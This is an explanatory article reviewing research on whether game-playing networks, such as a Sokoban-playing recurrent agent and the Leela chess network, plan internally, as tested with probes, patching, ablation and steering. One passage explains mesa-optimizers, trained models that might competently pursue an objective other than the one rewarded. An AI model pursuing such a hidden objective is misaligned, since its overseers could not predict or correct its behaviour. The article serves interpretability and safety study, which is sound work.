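# Evidence that game-playing neural networks learn to plan internally

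## What internal planning means and how it is tested

A game-playing neural network takes in a position and outputs a move. It computes the move through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, the network's activations, into the next. Training adjusts the weights in these layers until the network produces good moves, but no programmer specifies how it should choose them. The network might learn to plan internally, which means working out future moves in its activations and using them to choose the current one. Researchers have looked for internal planning in networks that play Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets), chess, Othello and Go, and in networks that solve mazes.

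### Search outside the network

Game programs have long planned by explicit search, and most of the vocabulary for discussing planning comes from that approach. The usual modern example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its network, which takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, making it a policy network. The network also returns a value, an estimate of how the game will end, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

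A separate, hand-written program called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses this network to choose moves. The program simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each position along a line, it picks a move that has a high probability according to the network, a high average value so far, and few earlier visits, so that it also explores neglected moves. When the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it, and uses the resulting value to update the averages of all the moves that led there. After many such lines, it plays a move according to how often it has tried each one from the current position. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the probabilities as limiting the tree's breadth and the value as limiting its depth. This guidance lets the program examine far fewer positions. AlphaZero examined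 about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat.

A programmer can inspect all of that planning by printing out the candidate lines and their values. Without the search program, the network can still play, choosing each move in a single forward pass (one run from input to output). In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine on the AlphaZero pattern, both with and without search. It reached an Elo rating of 2858 with 400 MCTS simulations and 2292 with the policy network alone. By the usual Elo formula, the version with search would take about 96% of the points in games between the two. The search adds a great deal of strength, but the network is a strong player without it, and any foresight it has on its own must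 be computed within one pass through its layers.

There is a reason to expect some. AlphaZero's training minimizes the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

in which *v* and **p** are the network's value and move probabilities, *z* is the actual result of the game, **π** is the distribution over moves that the search arrived at, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term pulls the network towards the search's conclusions. A network can score well on it by condensing something like a search into its layers. It can also score well by accumulating a very large stock of good rules of thumb, and the loss rewards either equally.

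### Model-based and model-free training

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and updates its weights to earn more reward. The training is model-based if the agent also has a model of how its environment responds to actions, which a planner can use. AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game as its model. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model from experience and runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) on it. A model-free agent is given neither a model nor a built-in mechanism for learning one.

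The main agent in the Sokoban work belongs in this last group. Guez, Mirza and colleagues built it from standard components in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and called the design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It is a recurrent network, which means it carries activations from one time step to the next. Unlike the networks in earlier attempts at learned planning, the DRC is not wired to mirror a search tree or another planning algorithm, so if it plans, it learned to do so from reward alone.

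Leela's chess network sits awkwardly between the categories. On its own it runs no search, but it learned from the output of one, so any look-ahead in it could be a compressed copy of a planner that its training data came from. This makes the DRC the more surprising case of the two. (The label "model-free" describes only what the builders supplied. A model-free agent may still end up with a serviceable model of its world somewhere in its activations.)

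### Why strong play does not settle the matter

On one account, a good game-playing network is a large collection of heuristics, which are rules that pick an action from features of the current position without working out what follows. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), who study the chess network Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to play forks from how they look on the board, and this would usually be the right move. The account has independent support, because networks of Leela's type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. The rival account is that training has produced a procedure that works out consequences, such as "knight here, pawn takes, rook gives mate". A network can do both, as human players do when they judge quiet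 positions by feel and calculate in sharp ones. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

A network's playing strength is little help in deciding which account is right, because both can explain the same strength. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations, using 15.3 billion examples. With no search program attached, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization does not explain the result. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the puzzle-solving to good value estimates, which the program follows greedily one move at a time. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a network of this kind may have learned to look ahead internally, in which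 case the look-ahead would produce the good estimates.

Guez and colleagues treated planning as a property of behaviour. They considered whether a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly should be excluded because of how it works internally, and accepted that their definition could include it. They measured whether the agent generalized to new puzzles, learned from little data, and improved when it had extra time before acting.

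That standard is reasonable for someone who wants an agent that solves puzzles, but not for someone who wants to know what the agent will do in untested conditions, where two mechanisms that used to produce the same behavior may produce different behavior. For this reason, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, insist on looking at internal structure. They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any optimization. They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. Such a model could competently pursue an objective other than the one its training rewarded, even in new situations, which is why people concerned with AI risk want to know whether ordinary training produces search.

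### Plan, look-ahead and search

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, needed a definition that a model-free agent could in principle meet, since older ones in reinforcement learning require an explicit world model. They settled on three conditions. An agent plans if it

1. forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions,
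2. evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences, and
3. acts under their influence.

How the agent predicts consequences is left open. The definition is close to the one that neuroscientists use for people and animals.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish plans from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if two conditions hold. First, a simple model *m*, such as a logistic regression, can read the plan from the network's present state. Given that state *z*ₜ and a hypothetical later situation *s*ₖ, *m* predicts the action the agent will take there, *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ), with sufficient accuracy on average. Second, if an experimenter changes *z*ₜ so that *m* reads out a different plan, the agent follows that plan. Search also requires generating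 several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value.

Look-ahead, the term Jenner and colleagues use for chess, is weaker than search. It requires the network to represent future moves and use them to choose its current one, but not to compare different lines of play.

A toy example shows how a network can have a plan without search. A robot stands at the bottom centre of a three-by-three grid with a pillar in the middle square, and the exit is in the top left corner. The robot can go *left, up, up* or take the longer route round the pillar, *right, up, up, left, left*. Suppose training has left its network with a single rule for this layout, which writes *left, up, up* into memory and then reads off the actions one at a time. An experimenter could decode this plan before the robot moved, and could make the robot go right by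 overwriting the plan with the long route. That meets both requirements for a causally represented plan. But the network did no search, because it never generated the long route or predicted where either route leads. It also fails the evaluation condition of Bush and colleagues.

A slightly more capable network might write down the route *left, up, up*, check it against the walls, and rewrite it if something is in the way. On a fair reading, this network satisfies all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions. It probably would not count as search for Taufeeque and colleagues, because it never compares competing routes. A network that stored two routes, scored them at three steps and five, and kept the shorter one would clearly count.

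With the left column clear, all of these networks send the robot left, up, up. If the column is blocked, the network with the single rule fails, unless its training included blocked columns, in which case it may have a second rule. The definitions also explain part of a disagreement in the Sokoban literature. Bush and colleagues describe their agent as planning by search, while Taufeeque and colleagues, who studied a very similar agent, report a causal plan and (with low confidence) no search.

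### The tests

The oldest test doesn't require looking inside the network. The experimenter gives a recurrent agent *thinking steps*, time steps in which it can compute but its observation stays the same and its actions have no effect. Guez and colleagues inserted up to ten of these at the start of a Sokoban level. If the agent then solves more levels, it would otherwise have moved before finishing its computation, and more rounds of the same computation improve the result. Planning algorithms improve in this way, but so does any process that improves by repetition, including a set of heuristics that gradually corrects its own first guess, so the test alone cannot distinguish them. Bush and colleagues made the test more specific by building levels in which a hasty first push blocks a corridor, and varying the corridor's length. If a search has to work back from the far end, longer corridors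 should need more thinking steps. The test cannot be used on a chess network that answers in a single pass.

A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations. In the Sokoban work, a probe takes the 32 activations that belong to one square of the board and predicts from which direction the agent will next step onto that square, if it ever does. The experimenter gets the labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it does. The probe multiplies the activations by one set of weights for each of five answers (up, down, left, right, never) and picks the answer with the highest total, so it has only 160 weights and little capacity to compute the answer on its own.

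A probe's high score has to be compared with a baseline. Bush and colleagues trained the same sort of probe on the raw board to measure how well it could do without the network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights, where it reached 15% accuracy, compared with 92% on the real network. When the probe clearly beats its baseline, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form as a result of training.

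The raw-board baseline is a weak comparison. In its smallest version, the probe gets only the contents of a single square, which isn't enough to predict where the agent will go. Bush and colleagues also tried larger patches, but a linear probe on any patch can only add up evidence, so a probe on the network's activations could beat it even if the network had done some useful processing short of planning. A worse problem is that a probe can find information the network never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues report a probe for the agent's own movements that scored 72.3 on F1 (a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as perfect). When they edited the activations to change what this probe read, the agent's action changed to match in only 7.1% of cases. A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because it rules out only the particular concept and format the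 experimenter tried.

To find out what information the network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see how the output changes. Activation patching uses two inputs, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one with a small but important difference. In chess, the clean input might be a puzzle with one winning move, and the corrupted input the same position with a piece shifted so that the move no longer works. The experimenter runs the network on both, then runs it on the clean position again while replacing one activation, such as the one for a given square in a given layer, with its value from the corrupted run. If the winning move now loses much of its probability, that activation carried information about the difference between the two positions, and the output depends on it.

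Researchers report such effects in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the move. If the network gives the winning move a probability of 50%, the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0. A fall of 1.5 brings the log odds to −1.5, the odds to *e*^−1.5 ≈ 0.22, and the probability to 0.22/1.22, or about 18%. This scale is useful because it does not flatten out near 0% and 100%, but the same change can correspond to quite different events. A fall of 1.5 also takes a probability of 90% down to 67%, in which case the network would still play the winning move.

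The results of a patching experiment depend heavily on how the position is corrupted. If the corrupted position differs a lot from the original, many activations will matter and the result will not single out specific ones. Jenner and colleagues selected small changes that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker version of the network. This makes look-ahead a more likely explanation for the effects they found but does not guarantee it, because the stronger network might have a subtler heuristic that the weaker one lacks. Patching also shows where information is, but not what it is. A square might matter because the network represents a rook landing there two turns from now, or because the square is currently under attack, and patching cannot distinguish these cases. For that reason, Jenner and colleagues combined patching with probes.

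Ablation is a blunter test than patching. The experimenter sets part of the network to zero and measures the effect on performance. This removes everything the part was contributing, while patching removes only the information that differs between two positions. If performance collapses, the network needed that part on that input. But a network may also fail simply because it has been damaged, and zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training. Experimenters can control for this by ablating comparable parts. When Jenner and colleagues cut the connections they suspected of carrying information about a future rook move, they also cut the corresponding connections for other types of piece and for a random square. If the first cut has a large effect and the others have small ones, that suggests the part has a specific function. Even then, it may have functions other than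 look-ahead.

Steering turns the logic round, and asks whether an experimenter can write a plan into the network and have the agent carry it out. The weights of a trained probe supply the means. If *w* is the set of weights for "left", adding *w* to the activations of a square pushes the network towards representing "left" there:

*g*′ = *g* + α*w*

where α sets the strength. Bush and colleagues used levels with a short and a long solution, of which the agent normally takes the short one, and counted a success only if the agent completed the level by the long route. For a control they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. A success of this kind is the best evidence of use that any of the five tests provides, since the experimenter predicts a particular new behaviour in advance, where patching and ablation usually predict only that the old one will suffer.

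Steering has no effect if the strength α is too small. If α is too large, the activations leave the range the network was trained on, and Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent begin to act at random. A low success rate may therefore reflect a badly chosen α. A high success rate can also mislead if the edited square is right next to the agent, because an instruction to go left at the next square may affect the next step directly, without involving anything one would call a plan. This becomes less plausible the further ahead the edited square lies.

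These methods are least able to show whether a network evaluates plans. A probe can show that a plan exists and steering can show that the agent follows it, but the robot with one stored route would pass both tests. Evidence of evaluation would include a candidate plan that the network represents and then drops, along with a quantity that tracks how good each candidate is. Bush and colleagues give examples of dropped plans, in which the decoded plan heads for a dead end and then changes. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to look for such a quantity and did not find one, though the network may represent it in a form that their probe could not detect.

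## A Sokoban agent that does better with time to think

### The puzzle and its levels

The DRC agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle video game in which the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of floor and walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free, and the level ends when every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so some pushes cannot be undone. A box pushed into a corner stays there, which makes the level unsolvable unless the corner is a target. Other mistakes only become clear later, such as when a player puts the nearest box on the nearest target and finds twenty moves later that it blocks the only way to another target.

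Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which Bush and colleagues cite as a mark of its difficulty. This means that a fast method for Sokoban would give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. But the theorem is about levels of any size, and the levels in this research are small. Four boxes and a player can be arranged on 64 open squares in about 38 million ways, and walls reduce that number. An ordinary search program solves such a level in seconds or minutes. The network has no search program attached, and has to play levels it has never seen.

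Guez and colleagues generated the levels and released them under the name Boxoban. Each is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets, and a wall round the edge leaves 8×8 playable squares. The *unfiltered* levels (900,000 for training and 100,000 for testing) come straight from the generator. To get *medium* levels, they trained a small agent whose memory they wiped at every time step, and kept only new levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. A full-sized agent failed each of the 3,332 *hard* levels ten times.

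"Difficult" therefore means difficult for networks of this family. Most of the results on thinking time come from the medium levels, which were selected because an agent without memory failed to solve them. An agent that can accumulate computation over several steps has more to gain on these levels than on a random sample.

The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Guez and colleagues give the step penalty as 0.01, while a later replication used 0.1.

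### The network

A DRC(*D*, *N*) has *D* recurrent layers and runs the whole stack *N* times before each action. Nearly all the work discussed here uses DRC(3,3). An encoder first turns the picture of the board into a grid *i*ₜ with 32 numbers for each square. The three recurrent layers, called ConvLSTMs, each keep a memory of the same shape. A layer updates the memory at a square using only the 3×3 patch around it, and applies the same weights everywhere on the board. The update has the form

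*c*′ = *a* ⊙ *c* + *b* ⊙ *u*

where *c* is the old memory, *u* is proposed new content, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The layer computes *a* and *b*, which lie between 0 and 1, separately for each entry, so it can keep what it has stored at one square while overwriting another.

If *F* stands for one run through the three layers and *s* for everything they remember, a full time step is

*s*ₜ = *F*(*F*(*F*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ).

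That makes nine successive layer updates between actions, and the memory then carries over to the next time step. With 3×3 patches, each update can move information one square, so a time step moves it about nine squares. A box's route around several walls may be longer than that. The layers also receive an average and a maximum taken over the whole board, which reach every square at once but don't show where anything is. The limited range of each time step is a simple reason to expect the network to need several of them to finish whatever it computes about a large or winding level.

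The replication's network has 1,285,125 parameters. Guez and colleagues reported 2,042,376 for theirs, but told the replicators privately that the two networks are similar in size and that some of the printed numbers were typographical errors.

Training is model-free, by an actor-critic method. The network outputs action probabilities π and a value *v*, its estimate of the reward still to come. The algorithm compares this estimate with the reward *g* that actually followed and shifts the weights in the direction

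(*g*ₜ − *v*ₜ) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ)

which makes an action more likely if things went better than expected after it, and less likely if they went worse. At no point does the algorithm ask the network to predict the next board or to name a later move.

### Three signs of planning

Guez and colleagues found all three of the behaviours they were looking for: generalization, data efficiency and a gain from extra time.

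After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. A ResNet, a conventional deep network without memory, solved 96%. I2A, an earlier agent with a built-in learned simulator of the game, solved 84% when retrained in the study's own setup, and two designs that mirror planning algorithms solved fewer than 60%. DRC(3,3) also worked on levels with more boxes than it was trained on. Its success rate fell by 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven, compared with 18.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1) and a previously reported 34% for I2A.

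To test data efficiency, the researchers trained the agents on only 10,000 levels, which the agents could repeat. DRC(3,3) then did 6.5 percentage points worse on test levels than on training levels, while the gap for DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. The larger network therefore memorized less, although larger networks are usually expected to memorize more.

Thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by about 5%, averaged over five separately trained networks that each played 5,000 levels. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory showed no such gain.

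The first two signs are weak evidence. Good heuristics generalize too, and a ResNet that solves 96% of new levels is only a few points behind the DRC. The replication also compared snapshots of the two kinds of network from different stages of training. A ResNet and a DRC that did equally well on unfiltered levels also did about equally well on medium and hard ones, which is evidence against the idea that recurrence gives the DRC a particular advantage on hard levels. A ResNet might plan within its single pass, so this result isn't evidence against planning, but it does mean that success on harder levels can't identify the recurrent agent's method. The third sign is more specific, and most of the later behavioural work has concentrated on it.

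### Six thinking steps

The agent of Guez and colleagues was never public. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) of their own for two billion steps on unfiltered levels and released it, along with a ResNet more than twice its size. Without thinking steps, the two networks solved the following shares of levels:

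| Levels | DRC(3,3) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (test) | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 26.2% |

They then repeated the first observation up to 16 times before letting the DRC act on the 50,000 medium levels. Its success rate peaked at 81.3% with six thinking steps, then levelled off or declined slightly. The 4.7% gain is in percentage points and equals a fifth of the levels the agent had been failing. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 4.7% for a different procedure, in which the network receives the first observation ten times. That looks like a mix-up with the original experiment, which went up to ten steps and, according to the replicators, produced a gain of 4.5%.

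The net improvement combines gains and losses. With six thinking steps, 6.87% of all levels went from failed to solved, and 2.23% went from solved to failed. The agent found a better-scoring solution to another 19% and a worse-scoring one to 5%. It solved half of all levels with the same score as before. It also solves one level from another collection with up to 16 thinking steps but fails it with 32 or more. A textbook search that keeps the best solution found so far would not lose solutions in this way, so if the network searches, it does not reliably keep its best solution.

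Without extra time to think, the agent often fails because it acts too hastily. In one level that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe, it immediately pushes a nearby box one square to the right. When it comes back for a second box, it can no longer get a third to its target. After six thinking steps, it starts with the second box and solves the level. On average, in levels that the agent solves only with thinking time, it takes longer to place each of the first three boxes than it did when it failed. Across all levels, however, thinking time leads it to place boxes sooner. The extra computation therefore does more than speed up a fixed routine, because it makes the agent put off an early reward in the levels where order matters. The researchers point out that haste may be a reasonable policy for an agent penalized for every step, since it solves most levels quickly and fails only some.

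By 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the total, the agent already did markedly better with eight thinking steps than with none. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent needs less extra computation on easier levels as its heuristics improve, and that it also learns to get extra computation on its own.

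They also used A\*, a standard search algorithm, to study which levels need more thinking time. A\* repeatedly expands the most promising position found so far, which means generating the positions one move further on. The most promising position is the one with the lowest sum of moves already made and estimated moves still needed. Here the estimate was the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target. They measured a level's difficulty by the length of its shortest solution and by the number of positions A\* expanded to find it. Levels that the network solved only after more thinking steps had longer shortest solutions on average, but the number of expanded positions was only weakly related to thinking time.

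If the network ran something close to A\*, it should need more time on levels where A\* expands more positions. The weak relation between the two makes this unlikely, but the network could still be running a search guided by better estimates, which is how the replicators interpret the result. Solution length should matter if the network extends a route over the board bit by bit, but also if information about distant walls and targets takes longer to arrive.

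DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and runs it once per step, also solves more levels when given time to think. However, the additional levels do not get longer as the number of thinking steps rises. A network can evidently benefit from repetition without being able to solve longer problems.

### Pacing

The agent gets no thinking steps during training, but it sometimes behaves as if it were taking them. In one medium-difficulty level, it walks down, up, down again and back without touching a box, then plays a correct solution. When it is given six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this behavior *pacing* and detect it by looking for cycles, which are stretches of play that end with the player and all the boxes back where they started. A cycle can't contain an irreversible push, so the agent loses only the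 steps it spends pacing.

Four steps of pacing incur 0.4 in penalties, and finishing a level earns 10, so on these figures alone, pacing increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. Training also makes later rewards count for less, which raises that threshold somewhat. Reward could therefore reinforce pacing on levels that the agent would otherwise make unsolvable.

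Several measurements support the idea that the agent benefits from the extra time a cycle gives it rather than from the movement itself. Most cycles start within the first five steps of a level, when a plan would be least complete, and giving the agent six thinking steps at the start, during which it stands still, removes about 75% of these early cycles. The replicators then took 13,702 cycles from anywhere in a level and replaced each one with the same number of thinking steps. In 82.39% of cases, the agent started no new cycle during an equally long period afterwards. In at least 60% of levels, it then went through exactly the same positions as it had after the original cycle, for at least 30 steps.

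The last measurement used a probe that predicts, from the network's internal state, the direction in which the agent will push each box. The probe's F1 score rose by 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles on medium levels, and by 0.84 points at comparable moments in levels where the agent was not cycling. The network's representation of its future pushes therefore became more accurate about two-thirds faster during cycles.

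*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, takes the disappearance of the cycles as confirmation that the network uses them to formulate a plan. That is a little too strong, because an indecisive agent would produce much the same data. It might set off towards one box, change its preference and turn back, completing a cycle while its representation of future moves was changing quickly. A few thinking steps beforehand would have let it settle on a box and avoid the cycle. This seems to happen in a level that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built with two equally good routes, where the agent goes three steps to the right, returns to the start and goes left. They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 score was 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, and they concluded that the network probably does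 not represent whether it is in a cycle.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Indecision may have produced the first cycles, and training may have kept them where the benefit of the extra computation outweighed the delay. The replacement experiment shows that the cycles give the agent useful computing time, but these measurements don't show whether the agent paces *in order to* get it.

### What the behaviour leaves open

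Heuristics that improve with repetition could account for much of this without any plan. Consider a network that learns only to mark dead squares, from which a box can never reach a target. Corners are easy to mark. A stretch of wall between two corners is also dead if there is no target along it, but a network that processes 3×3 patches has to spread that information along the wall one square at a time. Other squares may be dead because every push from them leads to a square already marked. Each round of computation makes the map more complete. An agent that used this map and otherwise followed simple rules would solve more levels after a few thinking steps, gain most on large or winding levels, and stop gaining once the map was finished. Its memory would contain no sequence of future actions.

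Such an agent fits most of the findings above, some better than others. The change in the order of boxes is harder to explain with a map of dead squares, because the hasty push in the failed level is harmful only because of what the agent needs to do later. A richer set of heuristics about boxes that block one another might still explain it. The real agent also fails in ways one would not expect from a competent planner. In one simple level, it keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

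Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) to connect the behaviour with what the network represents, saving a copy every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five thinking steps, and measured how well a probe could read its future moves from its memory. The two measures rose together, and copies benefited reliably from extra time only once the probe could read their future moves.

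## Reading and rewriting the Sokoban agent's plan

Bush and colleagues investigated whether planning explains why the agent improves with thinking time. They trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels. They then searched its memory for two pieces of information about each square of the board.

### What the probes read

The first is the *agent approach direction*, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the *box push direction*, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each is one of the four directions or "never". The values change during play because, once the agent steps onto a square, that square's approach direction refers to the next visit.

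The agent entering a square and a box leaving it are the same event, because an agent that moves left onto a box's square pushes the box left off that square. Probes for the opposite pair, the agent leaving a square and a box arriving on one, scored somewhat lower.

Most squares have the value "never" most of the time, so a probe that always gave that answer would be right very often. Bush and colleagues therefore scored their probes by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers. The one-square probes reached about 0.80, 0.86 and 0.85 in the three layers for the agent's direction, and 0.87, 0.93 and 0.87 for the boxes. Probes of the same size on the raw board reached 0.23 for the agent's direction and 0.25 for the boxes.

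The baseline probe, which reads the raw board, never predicted "up", "down" or "left", so the comparison is fairer when both probes are given a 3×3 patch. The baseline then rises to 0.46 for the agent and 0.52 for the boxes, but the probes on the network's memory still score much higher, at about 0.89 and 0.94. The wider view improves the network's scores much less than the baseline's, which suggests that the network stores most of what it represents about a square at that square.

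Bush and colleagues also tested a more obvious format for the plan, an ordered list of moves. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes could read a whole layer's memory and had 64 times as many weights, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan therefore looks more like a map covered in arrows than a list. The agent can follow the arrows from its current square, but the map does not show which box comes first and can hold only the next visit to each square.

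### How the decoded plans develop

When the researchers drew the decoded arrows on the board, most of them formed routes from particular boxes to particular targets, and they often made up a full solution very early in the level. But even in examples chosen because one layer held a complete solution, the other layers often had missing or wrong arrows. Most of the errors were in the agent's walks between pushes rather than in the box routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network works out the box routes first and then fits the agent's movements around them.

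The researchers also drew the map after every tick, which is one of the three runs through the layers in each time step. The drawings show routes growing from a box towards a target or backwards from a target towards a box. In some levels, the two kinds of route meet. Routes for different boxes can grow during the same tick.

Some routes also disappear. In one level, the map at first shows a box taking the shortest route, down a corridor to the nearest target. But the box would block the corridor, and the agent could no longer reach the side it has to push from. A few ticks later, a longer route has replaced the arrows in the corridor. In another level, the map shows two boxes going to the same target for the first three ticks. One of those boxes cannot reach any other target, and over the fourth and fifth ticks the other box's route shifts to a free one.

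The researchers then tried boards unlike any in training. The arrows still linked boxes to targets on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards with no player, although on some of the boards with no player the finished routes later faded completely. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the map changed to a route around it in all five published examples. When a wall's removal opened a shorter route, the map switched to it in three examples and kept the longer one in two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them.

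These observations come from handcrafted levels, with about five examples of each pattern and no count of how often the pattern occurs. The probes show only that some arrows vanish and others appear, although the captions say that the agent "realizes" a route is infeasible.

There is firmer evidence that the plans improve with time. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels and decoded the map after each tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. In a blog post about the work, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush argues that an agent looking up memorized responses would have no reason to show this improvement. A spreading map of dead squares also could not fully explain the result, because the improvement is in predicting the agent's own route. But the score compares the map with what the agent later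 does, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a bad route.

The corridor levels connect this growth with success. In these levels, pushing a box onto the target at the entrance too early seals off a second box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels with corridors of length 2 without any thinking steps, and needed one, two and three steps to do the same for lengths 6, 10 and 14. Each thinking step therefore let it handle about four more squares of corridor, or slightly more than one square per tick. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the planned first push changed once the path reached the entrance.

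### Steering the agent

Bush and colleagues tested steering on 25 levels they designed so that the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. To steer the agent onto the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every time step. They also added an arrow pointing along the long route, at the long path's first square or the box's starting square, until the agent had made that move.

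The table below gives the share of levels the agent then completed by the long route, averaged over five trained and five random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Same, random probes | Box's route | Same, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better than the random ones, and in the published examples the decoded map changed along with the behavior. But the random probes' success rates on the agent's path had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked in a large share of the levels. A likely reason is that almost any disturbance along the short path can stop the agent from taking it. Leaving out the "never" part of the edit also greatly reduced success on the agent's path and did less harm to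 the box routes. The higher figures for the agent's path therefore depend heavily on blocking the short path. The box results are lower, but they are better evidence that the agent follows the arrow itself.

A further experiment is stronger evidence than either of these because it made the agent play better. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a corridor and a tempting first push. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and most of them with enough. Instead of giving it thinking steps, they wrote a single arrow onto the target at the corridor's mouth, marking that the agent would later step there on its way in. The backward-growing path would have come to include this arrow on its own. The edit was highly successful at the second layer, with the agent pushing the box aside and solving the level. The edit was to the agent's path, but it changed what the agent did with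 a box. A simple link from an arrow to the matching action cannot explain that, so the network must have some way of detecting that the push and the path conflict.

Writing the box's new direction directly worked no better than a random vector at the second layer, but at the third it worked much better than the edit to the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts at the second layer, or between the second and third, and updates the box routes at the third.

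The gain from thinking time correlates with improvement in the agent's plans as well as with their readability. Among copies of the agent saved during training, those that solved more levels when given thinking time were also the ones whose decoded plans improved over the 15 ticks. This would be expected if better plans caused the extra successes, but both could also result from the network becoming more competent in general.

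### A parallel study on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues did a similar study on their own DRC(3,3), using levels from the hard set. Their probes could read 192 numbers per square, drawn from all three layers. They left out the first five steps of every level, when the plan is still forming. The probe for box directions correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to an unfiltered training level is 30 steps long.

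They also edited the activations more carefully. If *h* is the network's activations and *p* the probe's weights for the desired direction, the probe's reading is *h*·*p*, and the edit is

*h*′ = *h* + (*p*/‖*p*‖²) max(0, α − *h*·*p*)

This is the smallest change that brings the reading up to α, and it does nothing if the reading is already that high. They also set the readings for the other four answers to zero, then counted how often the agent's action changed to match.

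| What the probe reads | F1 | Edits followed, average | Edits followed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 scores are not directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, because the two groups averaged over the answers differently.

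Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case figure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would make the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later need to leave. For each box, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a deadlock. If each of the three attempts succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would succeed in 87% of cases, which is close to the reported 82.5%. The same calculation for the agent's direction gives 20%, against a reported 20.7%. The best-case figures therefore add little to the averages, and they do not show that deadlocks explain the failures.

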